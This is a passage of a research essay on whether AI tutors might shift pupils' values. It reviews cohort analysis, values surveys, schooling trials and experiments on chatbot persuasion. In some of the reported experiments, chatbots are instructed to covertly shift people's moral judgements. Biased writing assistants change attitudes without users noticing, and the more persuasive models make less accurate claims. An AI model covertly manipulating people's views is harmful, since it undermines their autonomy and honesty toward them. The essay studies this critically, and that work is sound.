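Researchers can also narrow the range of possible slopes by making assumptions about their signs. Suppose ageing alone doesn't make adults more independent-minded. In our example the age slope is the cohort slope minus 0.02, so the cohort slope can be at most 0.02 and the period slope must be at least 0.01. If we also assume that later cohorts are no less independent-minded than earlier ones, the cohort slope lies between 0 and 0.02. Cohort differences then account for between none and two-thirds of the 0.3-point gap between the two groups of fifteen-year-olds.

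That is still a wide range, but assumptions about the shape of an effect can narrow it. In earlier work on American homicide rates, Fosse and Winship assumed that the effect of age rises during adolescence and falls after young adulthood, and that the period effect did not fall during the crack epidemic of the late 1980s. Together these assumptions narrowed the range to almost a single estimate. For values, we might use the finding that openness to change declines in adulthood, but if the studies behind it compared people of different ages in a single year, they also could not separate the effects of age and cohort.

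Even if we knew the cohort slope exactly, we still wouldn't know what caused it. Nobody can change Leena's birth year while keeping her age and the date the same. Fosse and Winship therefore treat cohort as an indicator of other causes, which are usually unmeasured. When researchers say that cohort accounts for 0.2 points, they mean that something about being born at that time accounts for the difference.

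The better approach is to measure those causes. Fosse and Winship describe a model of political alienation that includes education, church attendance, unemployment and the Watergate scandal. If researchers measure every process through which at least one of age, period or cohort affects the outcome, they can estimate the total effects of all three. For our question, they would also measure hours of AI tutoring. But if hours rose on average by the same amount with every birth year, average hours would be birth year in different units and would not help separate the three effects. Measuring only tutoring would also leave out the other possible causes.

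### What else happened to Leena's cohort

Say Leena was born in 2011. She was eight or nine when the pandemic closed schools, eleven when ChatGPT came out, and fifteen when an AI tutor was commenting on her essays. If survey answers jump at her birth year, any of these could have caused it, and so could the phone she got along the way.

People born around 2000 can help researchers separate the effects of AI tutoring from those of smartphones and social media. Many had both as teenagers but left school before AI tutors arrived, so if independence was already rising among them, tutoring can't have started the rise. Within Leena's cohort, researchers would need to know when each pupil got a phone and how long she spends on social media, preferably from device records, as well as her hours with the tutor. If the heaviest phone users are also the heaviest tutor users, even good records may not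 be enough to separate the effects.

School closures varied in length from place to place. If they caused the change, it should be larger where schools stayed closed for longer. Researchers can test this by linking closure records to pupils' regions and ages. In a few years, they can also check by surveying children who started school after the closures but may have AI tutors.

Political events affect adults as well as pupils. Researchers who know the exact date of each interview can check whether adults' values changed in the same months as pupils', though young people may react more strongly to the same event. Such changes can be large enough for people to notice in themselves. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes test interviews in Germany in which several participants felt their personalities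 had changed since Russia's war against Ukraine and their own displacement, and asked whether to answer as their pre-war or current selves.

Migration can change a cohort's average without changing anyone's values. If the share of pupils with migrant parents rises from 10 to 20 per cent, and those pupils score half a point lower on independence, the average falls by 0.05 points. If researchers know pupils' and parents' countries of birth and dates of arrival, they can recalculate the 2026 average using the 2016 mix of pupils. This removes the direct effect of the change in mix, but not the effect classmates have on one another. To account for that, researchers also need to know the mix in each school.

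Family size usually changes slowly, so it is more likely to explain a gradual trend than a sudden jump. Leena's cohort may have fewer siblings to negotiate with than earlier cohorts. Researchers could use household registers, or a question about siblings, to compare pupils from families of the same size across cohorts and see whether the difference in values remains.

### What the long-running surveys can offer

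To see a jump, researchers need comparable measurements from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The European Social Survey used the same 21-item values scale from its first round to its eleventh, but replaced it in Round 12, in 2025–26, just as AI tutors were spreading. The survey is also moving from face-to-face interviews to questionnaires that people complete themselves.

The new scale has 20 shorter, gender-neutral items. One old self-direction item described someone who likes to think up new ideas and be creative, and its replacement is about developing one's own opinions. Sommer and colleagues say researchers can't compare old and new scores directly. They expect the relative importance of the values to stay largely stable, but acknowledge that nobody can verify this until the data are in. Giving the old scale to a random part of a new sample would help measure how much the change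 of scale affects scores.

The World Values Survey has seven waves of data from 1981 to 2022. Its eighth began in January 2024 and was planned to run until 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey*. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* keeps the questions from its long series and adds topics from European Union policy, such as the rule of law and non-discrimination, but its outline mentions no questions on AI. The Dutch part of the World Values Survey is unusual because it follows some of the same people through 2012, 2020 and 2026, as Boukes describes in *World Value Survey*, and the first two of those measurements predate ChatGPT.

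The civic education study ICCS is more suitable for pupils, who are too young for these surveys. It surveyed eighth-graders in 2009, 2016 and 2022, and IEA's *ICCS 2027* lists 27 education systems for the next round, including Estonia. Twelve of the 27 will also survey pupils in grade 11. But the results won't appear until 2028 and the full data until 2029. The 2022 round is also an awkward baseline because, according to ACER's *Civics and Citizenship Assessment*, its framework already had to cover pandemic disruption, migration and digital technology. If attitudes in 2027 depart from the earlier trend, researchers won't be able to tell when between 2022 and 2027 the change happened.

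An annual survey could date the change much better. *National Survey Results on Drug Use, 1975–2025* (Miech, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports half a century of results from the Monitoring the Future survey of American secondary pupils. It provides a long baseline for drug use, but that is a behaviour and so weaker evidence about values.

Information about AI use is harder to find for the years before 2022, and even now the clearest plans to collect it are mostly in surveys with other purposes. Isac, Sandoval-Hernández and Wagner (2024), in *ICCS 2027*, name "rapid AI evolution" among the challenges behind the study's revised framework, but naming it does not commit the study to asking pupils how much they use AI. The questionnaires in IEA's *TIMSS 2027 Frameworks* (2026) cover AI use, but TIMSS is a study of mathematics and science. According to IEA (2026), the computer literacy study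 ICILS will ask about AI in teaching and learning in 2028. IEA Insider (2024) reports that twelve countries added late questions on generative AI to the 2023 round of ICILS, but only for school principals.

Gallup's 2026 World Poll covers AI awareness, use and attitudes in more than 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that no standardised global data existed before. Researchers could match these figures to values surveys by country and age group, but even in a country where many people use AI and many value independence, the AI users may value it no more than anyone else. To examine whether they do, researchers need to ask the same pupils about both their AI use and their values.

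Researchers should also ask the pupils themselves. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 64 per cent of American teenagers reported using chatbots, while only about half of parents said their teenager did. But a pupil's answer depends on what she recognises as AI. ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) recommends that household surveys ask only about conscious use. If Leena's essay comments arrive through the ordinary school platform with no label, she may truthfully answer that she never uses AI, and researchers will count her among the pupils without an AI tutor.

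## How much has schooling changed young people's values before?

Before researchers survey Leena's classmates, they need to decide how small an effect they want to detect. If they plan for 0.2 SD and the true effect is 0.05 SD, they will probably miss it and may wrongly conclude that the tutor has no influence. Studies of human schooling give a rough guide to what size to expect. Some test programmes meant to change pupils' views, some test schooling that had no such aim, and others examine what happened after governments changed what schools taught.

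### Trials with human teachers

In the Indian state of Haryana, the human rights group Breakthrough sent facilitators into secondary schools about every three weeks to lead discussions about gender equality. In one session, pupils listed who did which chores at home, then discussed why women cook at home while men work as cooks in restaurants. *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes* (Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran, 2022) reports a trial in 314 government schools, 150 of them chosen at random for the programme. Pupils in those 150 schools had 27 sessions of 45 minutes over two and a half years, about 20 hours in all.

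Three and a half months after the programme ended, Dhar and colleagues surveyed nearly 14,000 pupils from both groups of schools. They combined 17 questions, such as whether women should work outside the home, into one index. Pupils in the programme schools scored 0.18 SD higher. In the control schools, 35.4 per cent of answers went against equality, compared with 29.9 per cent in the programme schools, so the programme changed about one in six of those answers. Two years after the programme ended, the effect was still 0.16 SD, and it was twice as large for boys (0.22) as for girls (0.11).

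In our terms these are attitudes, and the same ones the sessions addressed. Pupils also knew which answers the organisers would like. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers had asked pupils before the programme whether they had implausible virtues, such as never feeling jealous of another person's good fortune. The effect was about as large among pupils who claimed few of these virtues as among those who claimed many.

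The evidence on behaviour is weaker. Pupils from the programme schools reported more equal behaviour, by 0.20 to 0.23 SD, but they were not significantly more likely to call a number the researchers gave them to sign a public petition against dowry. Some may have been insincere in the survey, or they may have feared their families' reaction when the local newspaper printed the names.

An eight-year follow-up, *Reshaping gender attitudes in India through schools*, found that the effect on attitudes had shrunk but not disappeared by the time participants were about 20. The programme had no effect on women's education, employment or age at marriage. Participants' younger siblings and the fathers of boys who took part also held more progressive attitudes. A researcher who used siblings as a control group would therefore have underestimated the effect.

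A German trial measured prosociality, which is closer to a value. Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018), in *The Formation of Prosociality*, studied Balu und Du, a programme that gives a child of primary school age a volunteer mentor for a year. The researchers randomly picked 212 of 590 families with a low income, little education or a single parent, and offered them a place. Mentors and children spent about 92 hours together on average. The researchers then measured prosociality by combining the children's choices in dictator games, their answers to questions about trust, and their mothers' ratings of how the children treated other people.

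Children offered a mentor scored 0.27 SD higher than the control group. This is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes families who didn't take up the offer. It was large enough to close the 0.23 SD gap between children from poorer and better-off families, and it persisted two years after the mentoring ended. About 71 per cent of the families interviewed at the start, including the better-off comparison group, were still in the study by then.

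### Content, teachers and time at school

We can't tell from the Indian trial whether pupils responded to the arguments or to the people who presented them. Breakthrough chose facilitators partly for their dynamic teaching style. According to J-PAL's *Reshaping adolescents’ gender attitudes by encouraging students to discuss gender equality*, the curriculum had reached 6,250 schools in the state of Punjab by 2023. Dhar and colleagues write that ordinary teachers were meant to lead the lessons there, so an evaluation in Punjab could help show how much the facilitators mattered.

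In a statistical breakdown of mentoring's 0.27 SD effect, Kosse and colleagues attribute roughly 40 per cent (about 0.11 SD) to the child's contact with a highly prosocial adult and another 20 per cent (about 0.05 SD) to more intense social interaction. This breakdown is less reliable than the total because they randomised only the offer of a mentor, not how generous the mentor was or how much the pair did together.

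Schooling can also change values when nobody is trying to. Cappelen, List and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Early-Childhood Education on Social Preferences*, followed children assigned by lottery at age three or four to a full-time preschool, a parenting programme or neither. At six to eight, the children took part in experiments with real rewards, and those from the preschool were more egalitarian about what counts as fair. Cappelen and colleagues found that the parenting programme made children care more about efficiency relative to fairness. Efficiency in such experiments usually means making the total larger, even if the shares are less equal.

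In *Education as Liberation?*, Friedman, Kremer and colleagues (2016) studied a merit scholarship offered to girls in randomly chosen Kenyan schools. The scholarship raised test scores and secondary schooling. As young women, pupils from those schools were less accepting of domestic violence and of political authority, and they knew more about politics. But they felt no more able to influence politics, were no more active in their communities and expressed no stronger intention to vote.

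An AI tutor could have a similar effect just by teaching pupils more or persuading them to stay in education. Leena might become more willing to question authority because she has read more history, even if the tutor's comments were balanced. To isolate the influence of the comments, researchers would need a comparison group that learns just as much from another source.

### Political schooling

Historical changes in schooling can sometimes show whether an effect survives into middle age, which few trials last long enough to do. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) found that Germans who grew up under the Nazi regime were much more anti-Semitic than those born before or after. The surveys it used date from 1996 and 2006, more than fifty years after the regime fell. Anti-Semitism peaked among people in the middle of the age range, which a straight-line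 effect of ageing can't produce, so the finding avoids much of the age-period-cohort problem.

It is harder to tell how much of the effect came from schools, because young Germans met the regime's ideology in class, in the Hitler Youth, and through radio, print and film, as Voth (2015) notes in *Brainwashing for the long run*. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schooling was probably more effective than radio or cinema. They also found the largest increases in anti-Semitism among people born in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914, which suggests that indoctrination worked best where the prejudice already existed. This case shows that childhood influences can last for decades, but it is a poor guide to how much an AI tutor's essay feedback might change values, because the dictatorship used every channel to promote one hatred.

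East Germany offers a comparison within a single birth cohort. Two children born a few weeks apart could start school in different years if the cut-off date for enrolment fell between their birthdays. The older child had then received an extra year of socialist education by the time reunified Germany reorganised the schools. *Long-Lasting Effects of Socialist Education* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella, 2016) found that the extra year reduced people's chances of getting a college degree and affected men's later working lives.

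In a 2012 version of the study, the researchers argued that ending lessons in socialist values encouraged men to work and put in more effort. But reunification also removed barriers to college that were unrelated to merit, which gave young people a practical reason to study harder. We can't tell from people's degrees and jobs how much of the change was in their values.

The evidence from Catalonia is fragile. Its schools taught in Spanish until 1983, when the regional government added Catalan as a language of instruction. *Education, language and identity* (Clots-Figueras and Masella, 2013) found that people with more years of teaching in Catalan felt more Catalan, including some whose parents came from elsewhere. *Bilingual Education and Identity* (Caminal, Di Paolo and Ferrer-i-Carbonell, 2025) re-examined the reform and found effects close to zero on most outcomes.

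One reason for the disagreement is again the age-period-cohort problem. Clots-Figueras and Masella used data from a single survey in 2001, so they had to assume a shape for the effect of age to separate it from the effect of the reform. They chose a curve that could bend up to three times. When Caminal and colleagues used a curve with only one bend, the estimated effect of the reform practically disappeared. The original study also used a yes-or-no measure of identity that grouped people who felt "as Spanish as Catalan" with those who felt more Catalan, which put 87 per cent of the sample in one category.

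Caminal and colleagues used surveys from 2014 to 2020, which let them compare people born in the same year at different ages. They estimate that ten years of schooling under the reform lowered the share who felt "only Catalan" by 5 percentage points. Among people too old to have been affected by the reform, that share was 38 per cent. The study is still a working paper, but it is a reason not to treat the earlier finding as a benchmark.

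### Backlash

After the First World War, several US states barred the German language from their schools, hoping to make the children of immigrants more American. The ban appears to have strengthened the children's German identity instead. *Backlash* (Fouka, 2016) found that the affected children were later less likely to volunteer in the Second World War, and more likely to marry within their ethnic group and give their own children distinctly German names.

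Fouka attributes the backlash to parents who opposed the policy and put more effort into passing on their culture at home, and to the children's friends, who reinforced it. In slides from 2023, she presents data on schools, Sunday schools and church services in German as evidence that families made up for what the public schools had removed. But other research on English-only school laws, summarised by SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions, found very little average effect on immigrant children, including on their service in the Second World War. The findings may differ because the studies measured different outcomes in different groups of children.

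An average can also hide a backlash in a minority. Caminal and colleagues report that central spending on schools in Prussia increased support for nationalist parties overall but strengthened Polish identity among the Polish minority. In Catalonia, they found that the reform had no effect on the share of native Catalan speakers who felt "only Catalan", but that each year of exposure to it reduced the share among native Spanish speakers by 0.9 percentage points. Over ten years that would add up to nine points, in a group where only 15 per cent had felt that way without the reform.

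The same could happen in Leena's school. If the tutor raised independence by 0.1 SD among four-fifths of pupils and lowered it by 0.2 SD among the rest, whose parents responded by insisting on obedience, the average effect would be only 0.04 SD. Researchers could check for this by asking about parents' values before pupils start using the tutor, then comparing the effect across families with different values. In the Indian trial, pupils with more conservative parents changed their attitudes about as much as the others.

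### What carries over to an AI tutor

The Indian programme had an explicit aim, and a curriculum and staff to advance that aim. Leena's tutor may favour independence by accident, and most of its conversations with pupils are about topics such as photosynthesis or quadratic equations. These differences are a reason to expect its effect to be smaller than 0.18 SD.

But incidental influence may still be strong. Dhar and colleagues suggest that indirect approaches, such as assigning stories about powerful women, might work even better than explicit discussions of equality. They also cite evidence that television has changed how many children people want, and a study by Cantoni and colleagues that found pro-Communist messages in Chinese textbooks changed students' political views into adulthood. Parents who never notice that a tutor leans one way also have little reason to object, unlike parents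 whose language the state has banned from school.

Contact time is a reason to expect a larger effect. If Leena spends an hour a week with the tutor over three school years of 35 weeks, she will get 105 hours of individual attention. That is about five times as much as the Indian sessions provided, and slightly more than a German mentor provided in a year. But effects don't reliably grow in proportion to hours. The Indian programme achieved 0.009 SD per hour and the German one 0.003 SD. At those rates, 105 hours would produce effects of 0.95 SD and 0.31 SD. The higher figure is implausible, and even the lower one assumes that an hour of algebra influences a child as much as an hour with a devoted adult.

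Part of the mentors' influence may also depend on their being human. The children saw an adult give up free time for them week after week, which an AI tutor cannot do. If the tutor can offer intense interaction but not a generous role model, the 0.05 SD that Kosse and colleagues attribute to interaction may be a better comparison than the full 0.27 SD.

### How large an effect to plan for

Published effects are probably too large on average because journals prefer statistically significant results. Suppose many teams test programmes whose true effect is 0.1 SD, each with a standard error of 0.08 SD. Their estimates will vary by chance, and only those above about 0.16 SD ($1.96 \times 0.08$) will be significant and positive. If journals publish only these, every published estimate will overstate the effect by more than half.

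The Indian trial is less vulnerable to this than most because the researchers preregistered it, but an earlier version of the paper reported an effect of 0.25 SD instead of 0.18.

Few randomised programmes have been followed up for long. Kosse and colleagues write that large, long-term trials with primary-school children are rare and their results mixed, and they cite one older programme that had harmful long-term effects. The studies that measure effects latest in adulthood mostly use natural comparisons rather than random assignment, which makes other causes harder to rule out.

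In the two trials with comparable figures, deliberate programmes had effects of between 0.16 and 0.27 SD. For an AI tutor, we can halve India's 0.18 SD to 0.09 SD, because broad values are further from what the tutor teaches than questions about gender were from the Indian sessions. If incidental influence is half as strong as deliberate influence, the figure falls to about 0.05 SD. Both reductions are guesses, and years of contact could offset them. Still, they suggest that a study should be able to detect an effect of 0.1 SD, and preferably 0.05 SD. A study that could only detect effects of 0.2 SD or more might miss an influence as strong as that of the Indian programme.

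| Study | Design and sample | Effect | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhar and colleagues | Random choice of 150 of 314 Indian schools; about 14,000 pupils | Gender attitudes: +0.18 SD, later +0.16 SD | 3.5 months and 2 years after the programme |
| *Reshaping gender attitudes in India through schools* | Follow-up of the same trial | Attitudes: smaller effect still present | Average age 20 |
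| Kosse and colleagues | Random offer of a mentor to 212 of 590 German families | Prosociality: +0.27 SD, persisting | Soon after the programme and 2 years later |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Random assignment to preschool, parenting programme or neither | Preschool: more egalitarian; parenting programme: more weight on efficiency | Age 6–8, after assignment at 3–4 |
| Friedman and colleagues | Randomised scholarship programme for Kenyan girls | Less acceptance of domestic violence and political authority | Young womanhood |
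| Voigtländer and Voth | Comparison of German birth cohorts | Much more anti-Semitism in cohorts raised under Nazism | 51 and 61 years after the regime fell |
| Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella | School-entry cut-offs in East Germany | Lower chance of a college degree; no direct measure of values | Adulthood |
| Clots-Figueras and Masella | Years of exposure to Catalan teaching; 2001 survey | Stronger Catalan identity, now in dispute | 18 years after the reform |
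| Caminal and colleagues | Same reform; surveys from 2014 to 2020 | "Only Catalan": −5 percentage points after ten years of exposure | 31–37 years after the reform |
| Fouka | US state bans on German in schools | Backlash: less volunteering for war, more marriage within the group | Adulthood |

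## Do conversations with AI change values, and do the changes last?

The estimates so far come from human teachers and mentors. Researchers have also tested chatbots directly, usually by instructing one to argue for a position and then asking people their views, sometimes again weeks later. Most of these experiments concern political opinions, but Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested something closer to values. They report that five-minute conversations shifted young adults' moral judgements and that the shift was at least as large two weeks later. If the finding is right, a year of comments on Leena's essays could affect her values a great deal.

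### Five minutes on a moral scenario

Teng and colleagues recruited 53 people, with an average age of 23, through the University of Hong Kong. Each person read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. After each pair of ratings they talked with a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the same scenario again.

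For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's immorality rating without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios again.

The chatbot was instructed to raise first ratings below 5 and lower those above 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately and was 6.81 at follow-up. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 immediately and was 4.67 at follow-up, but this result comes from only 26 people, because the others had given no rating below 5. The control ratings barely changed.

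Teng and colleagues put the immediate effects at between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations (SD). But they had grouped the ratings into high and low, so ratings within each group varied little, which made the standardized effects larger. In their pilot study, people's ratings of a single scenario had an SD of about 2.4 points. By that measure, the immediate fall was about 0.2 SD and the rise about 0.5 SD, which are still large effects for five minutes of conversation. The claim that the effects strengthened over two weeks is less well supported, since ratings at follow-up did not differ significantly from those given right after the conversation.

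### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

A rating depends partly on circumstances at the time. Someone who has just argued with her boss may give the manager an 8, and two weeks later she is more likely to give a 7 than a 9. When people answer again, high ratings tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Since the chatbot was trying to lower high ratings and raise low ones, we would expect ratings to move in the intended direction by the follow-up even if the conversations had no effect.

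We can get a rough idea of how much this matters. If $m$ is the average rating and $r$ is the correlation between ratings on two occasions, people whose first rating was $x$ should give, on average, about

$$m + r(x - m)$$

the second time. The average first rating in this study was about 6.06. We don't know $r$ for these scenarios, but 0.65 is in the middle of the range for most items in the Japanese questionnaire mentioned earlier. With that figure, an average of 7.48 would fall by 0.50 points and an average of 3.19 would rise by 1.00 without any persuasion. The actual changes after two weeks were 0.67 and 1.48, so on these assumptions regression would account for about 70 per cent of each.

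To check for regression to the mean, Teng and colleagues split the control scenarios by first rating and compared high ratings the chatbot had tried to lower with high ratings it had left alone. Straight after the conversation, only the ratings it had tried to lower had fallen, and the low ratings showed a similar contrast. This is good evidence of an immediate effect.

Their check on the two-week result is weaker, because it compares the second rating with the third. Over those two weeks the high control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. This means the gap between them shrank, yet the researchers take it as a sign that persuasion lasted. We need to know how much each group changed between the first rating and the third, but they don't report that comparison.

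The index used to compare the two chatbots has a similar problem. Suppose someone's ratings of two scenarios go from 8 to 7 and from 3 to 4. If the chatbot had discussed those scenarios, both changes would count as positive because both went in the intended direction, and the average proportional change would be 0.23. If they were control scenarios, the fall would count as negative and the average would be 0.10. The persuasive chatbot would therefore look more influential even if the answers were identical.

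Choosing the direction of the push at random would solve this. Half the people who gave an 8 would then hear arguments for greater strictness, and regression would affect both halves equally.

The results on punishment also make it harder to say that anyone's values changed. Punishment ratings rose significantly only at follow-up when the chatbot argued for strictness, and never changed significantly when it argued for leniency. Teng and colleagues reply that their instructions targeted immorality ratings and that punishment is a separate judgement. That may be right, but a person who had adopted stricter standards would presumably apply them to more than one question. The follow-up also used the same eight scenarios, so we can't tell whether someone who had become more lenient about the manager would also be more lenient about a head teacher who hires his cousin, as a change in values would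 imply.

### What remains after a month

The experiments on political opinions are much larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to persuade British adults on 707 issues. They report 76,977 participants across three experiments. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. After talking to one version of GPT-4o, they ended up almost 12 points closer to the chatbot's side than a control group. In one experiment, the researchers asked people again a month later and found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

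Lin and colleagues found a similar rate of decay in an experiment published in *Nature* and summarised in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that remained after a month. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). In a related experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, the effect was more than 10 points, perhaps because people had less settled views about psychedelics than about Trump. If so, fifteen-year-olds might be easier to persuade than adults on many subjects, but these experiments didn't test that.

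To compare these results with the trials of human teaching, suppose political opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points. A 10-point shift would then be 0.33 SD, and the 4 points left after a month would be 0.13 SD, not far below the 0.18 SD that the Indian gender programme achieved with about 20 hours of lessons. But the chatbot had argued about the exact statement people then rated, whereas the Indian index covered 17 questions.

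How the chatbots persuaded people also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, and the best was to supply facts and evidence, which was 27 per cent more persuasive than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Suppose a chatbot persuades Leena to support a night-time curfew for teenagers by citing accident figures. She may care about independence as much as before and simply believe that the curfew would save more lives than she had thought. Her attitude has changed because her beliefs about the facts have, and her values may be exactly the same. (The facts may also be wrong, since the methods that made the models more persuasive made them less accurate.)

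It is less clear whether a conversation persuades people more than a page of text does. Knowing this would help us predict whether an AI tutor will influence pupils more than a textbook with the same lean. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two studies roughly agree on tailoring, since personal information added less than half a point on average in Hackenburg's British experiments. That information came from a few survey answers, though, while a tutor could draw on three years of Leena's essays.

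### Effects that fade or depend on the task

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) found much less lasting change. They asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to pick a political issue and state their position. Each participant then talked with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one of the parties and either agreed or disagreed with them. People's feelings towards the two parties were about 5 points closer together on average after talking with a chatbot posing as a supporter of the other party who agreed with them than after talking with one posing as a supporter of their own party who agreed with them.

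At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered a survey that Kim and colleagues presented as unrelated. The only effect that remained was that people who had encountered disagreement from their own side saw themselves as further from their party on the issue.

Participants' own positions on the issue hadn't changed even at first. Kim and colleagues designed the conversations to challenge people's expectations about the parties, not to change their positions. These conversations may be closer to tutoring than those in experiments where a chatbot tries to persuade people.

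The task people are given can matter as much as the chatbot. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own view on issues such as voting by mail. Most argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side, while 58 wrote an essay alone. People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved 0.43 SD further towards the other side than people who defended it in an essay. Among people who argued against their own view, the chatbot made no clear difference to their opinions, and those who used it reported understanding the other side less well at that moment than the essay writers did.

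The participants repeated the exercise on a new topic two weeks later. Over the whole study, neither kind of AI conversation significantly changed people's general tendency to see things from other points of view, the measure closest to a lasting trait. Comparisons with the essay writers are imprecise because there were few of them. Still, the same AI tutor might affect Leena differently depending on whether her teacher asks her to defend her opinion or attack it.

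Some people may move away from a chatbot's position. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 American adults discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. Two appealed to fiscal responsibility, one to argue for an increase and the other for a decrease, and the third was neutral. On an eight-point scale, the change among people who talked to the pro-increase chatbot was 0.43 points higher than in the neutral group. The pro-decrease chatbot had no significant effect compared with the neutral one.

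Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people reacted against a chatbot whose message clashed with their values. After talking to the chatbot that argued for cuts, 12 of 35 conservatives wanted to spend more than before. But so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot, and a difference of three people could easily be chance. Among liberals, 11 per cent wanted to spend less after talking to the chatbot that argued for increases, compared with 13 per cent after talking to the neutral one. The case of the children of German immigrants in the United States is still a better reason to look for backlash than this experiment.

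### Influence without an argument

Leena's tutor comments on her drafts rather than arguing with her about defence spending. The closest experiments are on AI writing assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early one, in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant was biased towards one answer were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

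*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty and standardised testing in education, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side, and most people noticed neither the bias nor its influence on them. The assistant had more influence than the same suggestions shown as ordinary text, so part of the effect seems to come from putting the ideas into one's own writing. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale. That would be very large compared with the effects of school programmes, but the figure comes from a short news summary. Participants were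 surveyed after the task, so we don't know how long the shift lasted.

Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. In contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that when ChatGPT openly argued with people about economic misconceptions, it was less persuasive if they thought it was politically biased. Perhaps people find it easier to discount an opponent they believe is biased than a sentence they have already adopted as their own. If so, telling Leena's class that the tutor leans towards independence might not protect them much.

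An AI system can also influence people without giving reasons or being used to persuade them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people judged whether groups of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI system's answer. When the system disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Their own judgements also became more biased. However, judging faces is very different from choosing between independence and obedience.

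In the persuasion and writing experiments, researchers chose which way the AI would lean. If a school's tutor leans at all, the direction depends on its training and instructions. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that an AI can treat two sides of an argument differently without anyone intending it. They told their chatbots to stick to facts, but the ones supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, across several countries and models. This difference in accuracy doesn't measure the models' values.

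A tutor's value profile is the pattern of value judgements it expresses or favours. To measure it for Leena's tutor, researchers could submit 200 pupils' drafts with the school's own instructions switched on. They would count how many comments appeal mainly to the writer's own judgement and how many appeal mainly to her obligations. If the counts were 140 and 60, the tutor would lean towards independence in this kind of task. The drafts might invite such comments, though, so human teachers should comment on the same drafts for comparison. Giving the underlying model a values questionnaire would be quicker, but its answers might not match the comments it writes as a tutor. Researchers would also need to repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

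Even a tutor that seems neutral may change pupils' views. In Wise and colleagues' experiment, people who talked to the neutral chatbot lowered their preferred defence spending by 0.25 points on average, compared with 0.44 for those whose chatbot argued for cuts. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the neutral conversation caused the drop or people would have changed their answers anyway.

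### From minutes to years

None of these experiments measured pupils' values after AI tutoring. They mostly show what happens when an AI system pushes adults towards a particular answer for a few minutes. Pupils may be easier to influence, since Daniel and colleagues found that children whose priorities don't yet fit together well are more likely to change them. But a tutor's comments on essays may not lean the same way every week.

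The hardest thing to extrapolate is the number of conversations. Suppose each weekly session moves Leena by 0.01 SD towards independence, which is too little for any of these experiments to detect. If 40 per cent of the effect remains after four weeks, as in the British experiment, and it keeps fading at the same rate, then about 80 per cent survives from one week to the next. The total effect then levels off at about

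$$\frac{0.01}{1 - 0.80} = 0.05 \text{ SD}$$

after a few months, however long she keeps using the tutor. But perhaps 60 per cent fades in the first month and the rest is permanent. In that case, 105 sessions over three school years would leave a lasting effect of $105 \times 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.42$ SD.

The second figure is probably too high, because later sessions would add less once Leena agreed with the tutor. Still, both patterns of fading fit a single follow-up after one month equally well, and one predicts eight times as much change as the other. Asking the same people again after three and six months would help show which is closer to the truth.

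## What would a randomised trial need in order to detect value change?

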